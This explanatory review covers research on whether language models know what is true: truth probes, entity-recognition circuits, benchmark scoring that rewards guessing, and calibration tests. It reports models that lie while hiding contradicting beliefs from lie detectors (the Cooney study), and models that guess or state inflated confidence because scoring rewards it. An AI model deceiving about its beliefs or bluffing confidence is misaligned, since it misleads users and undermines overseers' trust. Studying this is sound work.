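As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, known as activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. They feed the model statements already labelled true or false, record the activations *h* at the last word, and fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

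probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

comes close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Here *w* · *h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along it a statement falls. Because a linear probe can do so little by itself, its success suggests that the information was already in the activations in an accessible form.

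According to a review of earlier work by Ravfogel and colleagues, probes have found such directions in many models, and a direction learned from one subject often works on others. Pushing a model's activations along the direction also makes its output more truthful, so the model appears to use the information.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested how far one version of the method generalises. They applied a probe, a small neural network based on a design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, to LLaMA 30b, an open-weight model from Meta. The statements covered subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and they tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. Accuracy was about 82% on scientific facts and 72–77% on companies, compared with about 50% for guessing.

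They then added negation, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated scientific facts, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, so the negation seems to have affected these probes' output, but far too little. Adding the original statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

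Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in others. The feature could be "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" or "found in textbooks". Better training data can rule out some of these, but researchers can only train on statements whose truth they know, and most of those are commonly believed and appear in textbooks.

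Another method trains a probe without labels, using pairs made up of a statement and its negation. It requires the two probabilities to add up to 1 and to be far apart. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on LLaMA 30b, the probes met both requirements almost perfectly but were right only 50–57% of the time. Most had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation. Logical consistency can't single out truth, because the probabilities of "true and widely believed" and its opposite also add up to 1.

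Even an accurate probe may not show what the model relies on. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster makes good predictions by reversing the uncle's tips, but those predictions are not what the uncle believes. Experiments that alter activations and measure how the output changes, like those in the review, are stronger evidence of what the model relies on than a probe's accuracy.

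A two-way probe also has to label every statement true or false, even one about a person who never appeared in the model's training text. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) propose a probe with more than two classes to correct what they consider flawed assumptions in earlier methods.

Newer and larger tests have not removed these doubts. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, evaluated four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open-weight models prompted to lie. All four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and both probes did much worse on these. Only a detector that read the model's written working remained strong, with 82% accuracy when lies and honest answers were weighted equally. It did well partly because Cooney's selection of models favoured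 beliefs that showed up in the working. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Deliberate lies differ from honest-looking errors, but the result is still a reason not to treat any probe as a direct reading of belief.

### Familiar names and invented facts

A narrower signal is whether the model recognises the person or thing in a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for this signal with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many components, or features, only a few of which are active at once. They found directions that indicate whether a model can recall facts about the entity, and they describe this recognition as a key part of what determines whether the model will hallucinate.

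The mechanism is easiest to follow in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller chatbot models. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model supplies "Pickleball". If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it is sorry but has no record of such a person. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, and the unfamiliar name increases their activity. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features linked to familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

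Researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features during the Jordan question, it sometimes expressed uncertainty. However, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. The features therefore explain only part of the behaviour.

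A model can recognise a name without having the fact it is asked for. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Features for known names and answers were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

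This may explain some of the invented references that the singleton rate fails to predict. A familiar author's name can switch off the model's tendency to abstain even if the model doesn't reliably remember what the author wrote. A single case can't show how many invented references arise this way. The same failure could occur when someone asks about the fee on an obscure fund from a famous investment company, although nobody has traced that case.

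The circuit also complicates the claim that the model is indifferent to truth, because it affects whether the model answers and is related to what the model can recall. But the circuit checks the name in the question, and Fisher's condition requires assessing the content of the answer.

### Internal accuracy signals and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence ought to reflect any indication in its activations of how likely it is to be right, but *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that the two are largely separate in three open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The study used four question sets: MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), TriviaQA (trivia) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

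The researchers had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict that share from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it began to answer. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances of being right. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

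Miao and Ungar used cosine similarity to compare the directions that the two probes had learned. This measure is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Moving the activations along the confidence direction would therefore barely change the accuracy probe's reading. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the signals are about as unrelated as chance would make them. When Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions for each signal, the average angles were 76° to 80°, compared with about 79° for random sets.

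The figure depends partly on how the directions are defined. When the researchers instead used the difference between average activations for high and low values, the similarity reached +0.26 for a model that only rated its confidence. For a model that had to state its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, it fell as low as −0.63, so the two directions were partly opposed. Miao and Ungar suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem may register as confidence, but they did not test this.

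They also changed stated confidence directly through steering, which means adding a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations while the model writes. On MATH, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 86% with the strongest upward push and 18% with the strongest downward push. To improve calibration, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then chose the push that would bring its stated confidence to that level.

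They measured the result by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The results on MATH were:

| Model | Error without steering | Error with steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, which does not match their figures for two of the three models. The gain is large in all three, but much of it comes from the probe, since a program could show users the probe's estimate without steering the model. Training the probe also requires many questions with known answers, which are harder to collect for open-ended financial advice than for mathematics.

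The models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether larger ones behave the same way. The accuracy probe might also work partly by detecting difficult types of question, much as the truth probes seem to have detected features that merely correlate with truth. It gives one estimate per question, before the model answers, so a user cannot use it to decide which of two conflicting answers is right.

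Post-training does not seem to erase the confidence direction. Directions taken from the pretrained models also shifted the stated confidence of their chatbot versions, and Qwen's fell from 88% to 39% under the strongest downward push. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor calibration is a failure to read out information the model already has, "not a knowledge deficit". Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Models do carry partial information about whether they are likely to be right, and their answers often fail to express it. But the accuracy probe left 45% of the variation in Qwen's results unexplained, and no way of reading activations can recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

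## Benchmarks across model releases, and how their scoring rewards guessing

A model's internal signals about its own accuracy help users only if the model abstains when those signals indicate that its answer is likely to be wrong. Benchmarks measure how often it abstains, but they also encourage guessing, because developers use scores to choose between versions of a model, and most benchmarks give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

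### Right, wrong and withheld answers

One of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA asks in which years the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A grader, usually another language model, labels each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. Accuracy stays the same if a model swaps every wrong answer for an admission that it doesn't know, but the hallucination rate falls to zero:

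hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + withheld answers)

Suppose two invented models take a test of 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 24/40 = 60% |
| Model B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 40% | 6/60 = 10% |

Model A answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't, it usually gives a false answer, while model B usually answers "I don't know." Model A would be more helpful to somebody stuck on a crossword, but a person who acts on every answer without checking would act on 24 false answers from A and six from B.

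The rate is easy to mistake for the chance that a given answer is false, which is 29% for model A (24 wrong out of 84 answers) and 13% for model B (6 out of 46). A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a perfect rate of 0% but be useless. Learning more can also make the rate worse. If model A learned the answers to the 16 questions it declined to answer, it would have 76 right and 24 wrong, and its rate would rise from 60% to 100% with no new errors.

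Definitions of "hallucination rate" also differ. Kalai and colleagues (2026) use the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would be 24% for model A and 6% for model B. Comparing figures from two sources therefore requires checking which denominator each one uses.

### OpenAI's releases in 2025

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released in April 2025, included results on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about people. The older reasoning model o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and 16% wrongly. The newer o3 answered 59% correctly and 33% wrongly, and o4-mini, a smaller model, answered 36% correctly and 48% wrongly.

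o3 gave more right answers than o1, but also twice as many wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. If both models abstained on all the remaining questions, the hallucination rate rose from 30% for o1 to 80% for o3.

The next generation of models abstained more. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but OpenAI's figures convert to hallucination rates of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Kalai and colleagues later ran the same comparison, and their figures convert to 97% for o4-mini and 25% for the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini. The rates differ by up to eight points between the two runs, so small differences on this benchmark may not mean much.

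When the test was rerun with an instruction to make a best guess every time, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. The older model, o4-mini, had looked more knowledgeable in the ordinary test only because it guessed more. GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Under the new instruction it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

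System cards still vary in what they report. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 as the source of a "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Google's 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reports results on several well-known benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, but the cards they cite for this contain companies' tests of their own products. An outside test that uses the same questions for every model is a better basis for comparing companies.

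### A year of AA-Omniscience results

One such test is AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models independently of their developers. Its 6,000 questions are derived from authoritative academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six domains, including business, health and law. The main result is a net score from −100 to 100, calculated like Anthropic's, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones.

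When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus came first because of its low hallucination rate, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, which ranked high mainly because of their accuracy. Some models guessed almost every time. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* puts Gemini 3 Flash's hallucination rate at 91%, although it was among the most capable models available.

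Google's later models guessed less. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. As of 30 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) listed a rate of 15% for Google's new model and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and Astra 63%, but their net scores were 42 and 43, so the net score alone hides a large difference between the two models.

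In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, which leaves out questions that were too easy to separate the models. Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. Removing easy questions should lower accuracy, but it should hardly affect the hallucination rate, which is calculated only on questions the model didn't get right. Something else about the questions, the grading or Argon itself probably changed, so results from before and after the switch are not comparable.

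Developers could in principle train their models on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average, so training on the published questions does not seem to have inflated the scores much.

All the results below are from version 1.1, as of October and November 2026. The effort setting, in brackets, controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

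| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | about 65–79% | about 12–21% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from published ones. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it must be wrong on about 12% of all questions. That is 57% of the 21% it did not get right, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the 59% rate and ranks its accuracy below only Fable 5.2's, so its accuracy can only be given as a range.

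As in the invented example, Fable 5.2 probably has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more and so has fewer questions to guess at. When Fable 5.2 answers, it is wrong about 13% of the time, compared with about 21% for Opus 5.5, 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Argon. These figures matter more than the hallucination rate to someone who will act on the answer, though Argon gets the lowest figure by leaving about half the questions unanswered.

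Small models can abstain well. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has a hallucination rate of 8% on the same leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know" to any question in the language, whereas one with some ability has to determine how confident to be in its answer.

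Over the year, the best net score rose from just above 0 to 67, on a version of the test that is harder for most models. The tendency to guess fell steeply in Google's models but rose in OpenAI's flagship, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Two figures for Gemini 4 Carbon

Published reports of Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate disagree. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a rate of 4.2%, citing version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience but no effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives 11%, also on version 1.1.

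The 11% and 4.2% figures are almost certainly both correct, but for different reasoning effort settings. The 11% figure is for high effort, and the firm's leaderboard gives 4% for the same model at medium effort, which fits 4.2% after rounding. But Voss's description of the model as hallucinating 4.2% of the time is misleading, because the figure is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers.

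One possible reason a model guesses more when it reasons for longer is that the extra reasoning turns up a plausible answer where a shorter attempt would have ended in "I don't know". Some of those answers will be right, but the two hallucination rates alone do not show how many.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) had already raised a similar concern about reasoning models. It collected 20 datasets of questions that a model should not simply answer, for example because nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise or essential information is missing. Among the 20 models tested, training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train such models most heavily. Larger models did little better than smaller ones,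 and a carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

Questions about personal finance often leave out necessary information. Somebody who asks how much tax is due on a sale of shares may not mention the country, the purchase price or how long they held the shares. A model should ask for the missing details, but SimpleQA cannot test whether it does, because each of its questions is complete and has one accepted answer.

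A likely cause is how developers reward reasoning models during training. In mathematics, they can automatically check a final answer against a known solution, but a model that points out a missing number has no final answer to check. The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and the Gemini 4 results show that a model can reason at length and still abstain often. The problem therefore seems to come from what training rewards rather than from long reasoning itself.

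### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring gives models an incentive to guess. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right if it answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong or withheld answer earns none, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and on average it scores better whenever there is any chance of being right, as with a blind guess at a birthday, which has one chance in 365.

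Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. On average, answering earns

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only when

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. If a right answer about a pension withdrawal would save a person $100 and a wrong one would cost them $900, the penalty is 9. A model with an 80% chance of being right should abstain, because following its answer would lose the person $100 on average.

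The penalty can reverse the order of the two invented models:

| Penalty *L* | Answer only above | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 50% | 36 | 34 |
| 3 | 75% | −12 | 22 |
| 9 | 90% | −156 | −14 |

AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so models that guess a great deal can still lead its ranking. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2 would drop from 67 to about −29, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 17 and Argon about 29. This comparison is rough because a model might abstain more often if told to answer only when 90% sure. But it shows that no single ranking suits both trivia games and decisions about a pension.

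Most benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues selected ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so a bluff can still score higher than "I don't know".

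Another of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 very hard questions, and its organisers also publish calibration error. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error is no substitute for measuring hallucination, because a model that got every answer wrong while stating 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

They argue that these scores affect the models themselves. Developers choose training data, network designs and methods partly by how they score on leading benchmarks. A technique that makes a model abstain more tends to lower its accuracy, so it looks worse. Adding a separate hallucination test won't help much if dozens of more prominent tests still reward guessing. Better models and web search won't remove the incentive either, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, and a guess on those can still only gain points.

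The benchmarks have since changed a little. AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's best-known ranking. The firm's version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

However, models that compete on the same leaderboards have hallucination rates from 4% to 59%. If scoring alone determined how much a model guesses, the differences should be smaller. Developers can evidently decide how much a false answer matters to them. Another difficulty for the argument is that the newest models from OpenAI, where it originated, are among those that guess most.

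### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question. They call this an open rubric; under a closed rubric, the model isn't told how its answer will be marked. For example, the question could include a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer or, equivalently, 75% credit for abstaining. A model could then guess freely when there is no penalty for errors and hold back when the penalty is large, as students do in exams.

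They tested whether such a rule would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the ordinary condition, each model answered each question once. In the other, it answered twice independently and judged whether the two answers were consistent. The program returned the first answer if they were and "I don't know" if they weren't. The researchers chose this method for its simplicity and note that others may work better.

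The models were run in February 2026, and GPT-4.1 graded their answers. The table gives average scores per question, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for an error.

| Model | Closed, *L* = 0 | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open, *L* = 0 | Open, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with consistency check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
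| with consistency check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with consistency check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with consistency check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Under the usual scoring, a closed rubric with no penalty for errors, the check lowered every model's score. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but its score with errors penalised rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, which fell from 44% to 14%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. The check reduced Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers less, from 30% to 20%, and it cannot catch an error that a model makes twice.

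With an open rubric, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty, so a developer comparing scores would have reason to adopt it. At *L* = 0, errors carry no penalty and abstaining is pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The gain there shows that a system can adapt to a stated rule, not that abstaining raises plain accuracy.

Telling models the scoring rule also raised their scores, even without a consistency check. Grok 4's penalised score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told it would lose a point for each error, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 changed most under the opposite instruction, to guess whenever unsure. Its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, so it had been withholding answers that were sometimes right.

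The results were much worse at the thresholds that matter for high-stakes questions. With penalties of 3 and 9, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% or 90% confident, respectively. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to every question. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

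Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They ran the models on default settings without equalising cost, so the experiment is not a ranking of the four companies' products. People seldom state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot, so the closed rubric is closer to ordinary use in this respect. Sorting replies into right, wrong and withheld also provides no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1837", which may be the most useful reply in many conversations.

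The experiment is also limited to finished models. It shows that changing the scoring would favour one method of reducing their errors, but it does not establish the larger claim that developers would produce models that hallucinate less if they trained and selected them under open rubrics.

### Other explanations for persistent guessing

Competition for users may be a bigger reason than benchmarks that developers release models that guess. A chatbot that declined half of all factual questions could lose users to one that always answered. Preference alignment can also encourage guessing, if the people who compare two replies favour the more definite one. Users who can't detect errors have little reason to object. If competition is the main cause, new scoring rules will change little until users, courts or regulators penalise companies for false answers.

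Another explanation is that models are bad at judging when they are likely to be wrong. The open-rubric experiment offers some evidence for this. If models guessed only because nobody had told them that errors would be penalized, stating a penalty of 9 should have kept their scores from falling below zero. Kalai and colleagues could reply that developers had never trained these models to follow such rules, and that better incentives would lead developers to do so. The consistency check gives this reply some support, since a system can avoid many errors with only a second answer and a comparison.

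These causes can reinforce one another. After pretraining, a model can only guess at some facts, reasoning training rewards it for reaching an answer, and both leaderboard scoring and customers may favour the version that sounds sure. To separate these effects, researchers would need to train copies of one model that differ only in how training and selection penalise errors, then test whether users still chose the more cautious copy.

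## Tests of whether models know how likely they are to be right

Models may keep guessing because they are bad at judging when they are likely to be wrong. Researchers can test this by recording a model's confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100%, and comparing it with how often the answers are right.

### Calibration error, Brier score and discrimination

For each of *N* answers, let *p*ᵢ be the confidence in answer *i*, written as a number from 0 to 1, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To find the expected calibration error, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. They then average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to fuller bins:

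calibration error = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |average confidence in bin *b* − accuracy in bin *b*|

where *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*. The result can change with the number of bins. The Brier score avoids bins by taking the squared error of each answer:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A perfect Brier score is 0. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right. Its calibration error is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. Each right answer has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one has a squared error of 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is the average, (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. If the model had stated 60% confidence each time, its Brier score would have been 0.24 and its calibration error zero.

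Lower Brier scores are better, and a model minimizes its expected score by giving the actual probability that its answer is right. If that probability is *q* and the model gives *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

However, a model that says 60% every time gives no hint as to which four answers are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that any model can reach zero calibration error by always stating its average accuracy. What such a model lacks is discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC:

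AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence than wrong one) + ½ P(tie)

for a right and a wrong answer picked at random. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same ten answers can produce very different results:

| Confidence stated | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 30 points | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 points | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the six right, 10% on the four wrong | 10 points | 0.01 | 1 |
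| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 37 points | 0.29 | 1 |

The last model has the worst calibration error, but someone who knew to reject answers with less than 90% confidence would catch all its mistakes. With enough past answers, a developer can correct a model that consistently overstates its confidence, but no correction can separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives them all the same confidence.

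### Three sources of confidence

The most direct source of a model's confidence estimate is its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" serves as the model's confidence in option B. This is harder with free text, because the model splits its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it to judge an answer separately. They show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and record the probability it assigns to the word "true", which they call P(True).

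The third source is stated confidence, where the model writes "90%" or "high" when asked how sure it is. This is easier to get from an ordinary chatbot than other confidence signals, such as probes of the model's activations or agreement among repeated answers. But the model produces the rating in the same way as any other text, so it may write "90%" because people often do.

### How post-training affects calibration

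Early language models did badly on these tests. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) examined whether the probabilities of three models, including GPT-2, were well calibrated on question answering, and found that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion after testing Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them without post-training. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt labelled each option with a letter. Calibration improved with model size and with the number of worked examples in the prompt, but worsened when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, also helped to separate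 right answers from wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic and programming, although the models tended to find their own answers more plausible than other answers.

The researchers then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model trained to do this on trivia could partly predict which mathematics and programming problems it could solve, but its probabilities for them were poorly calibrated.

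Post-trained models looked miscalibrated in the same study, though adjusting the temperature largely fixed this on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 also became less well calibrated after post-training, although its average score on multiple-choice exams stayed about the same.

Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU. Post-training and the chat format together raised average accuracy from 68% to 73%, but calibration became much worse however the researchers measured confidence. These are averages of their results for the six models:

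| Source of confidence | Calibration error, pretrained | Calibration error, post-trained chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 6 points | 22 points |
| P(True) | 10 points | 29 points |
| Stated percentage | 39 points | 61 points |
| Stated in words | 34 points | 50 points |

The errors for stated confidence are so large partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options, including the three wrong ones. A model that is fairly confident in any answer it is shown does very badly on this test. The figures therefore do not mean that a chatbot's confidence in the answer it chose is typically off by 61 points. The difference in method may also explain why earlier work found instead that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models.

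Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. They showed models identical answers, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher for answers presented as the model's own, by 16 points when measured with P(True), 18 when expressed as a percentage and 27 when expressed in words. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

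Someone who wants a less inflated figure can therefore paste an answer into a new conversation and ask how likely it is to be right, though the figure will probably still be too high. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but even when the answers appeared to come from the user, the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method.

One likely cause is the reward used in post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models, which stand in for human preferences, give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are correct.

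### ConfidenceBench

The experiments on open-weight models do not show how well the leading commercial models state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using stated confidence because companies often withhold token probabilities.

The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the team wrote itself and keeps private so that models cannot train on them. There are 50 in each of four categories:

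- **Spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
- **High-precision mathematics**, where one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer.
- **Word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- **Unknowable facts**, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

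Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. If a model refused or its reply was unreadable, the researchers picked an answer at random and recorded 25% confidence.

Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows some of the results. Its last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, gives the score each model would have had if it had always stated its own average accuracy as its confidence.

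| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

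ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 led it on the Brier score only before rounding, which is far less than the variation between runs. The last column is better evidence. Opus 4.6's confidence improved its score by 43% over a constant figure, compared with 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had reached the same score largely by getting more questions right.

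A model can score below the random baseline even when its confidence carries some information about whether it is right. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, did slightly worse than the baseline but better than if it had always said 67%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better if it had given the same confidence for every answer.

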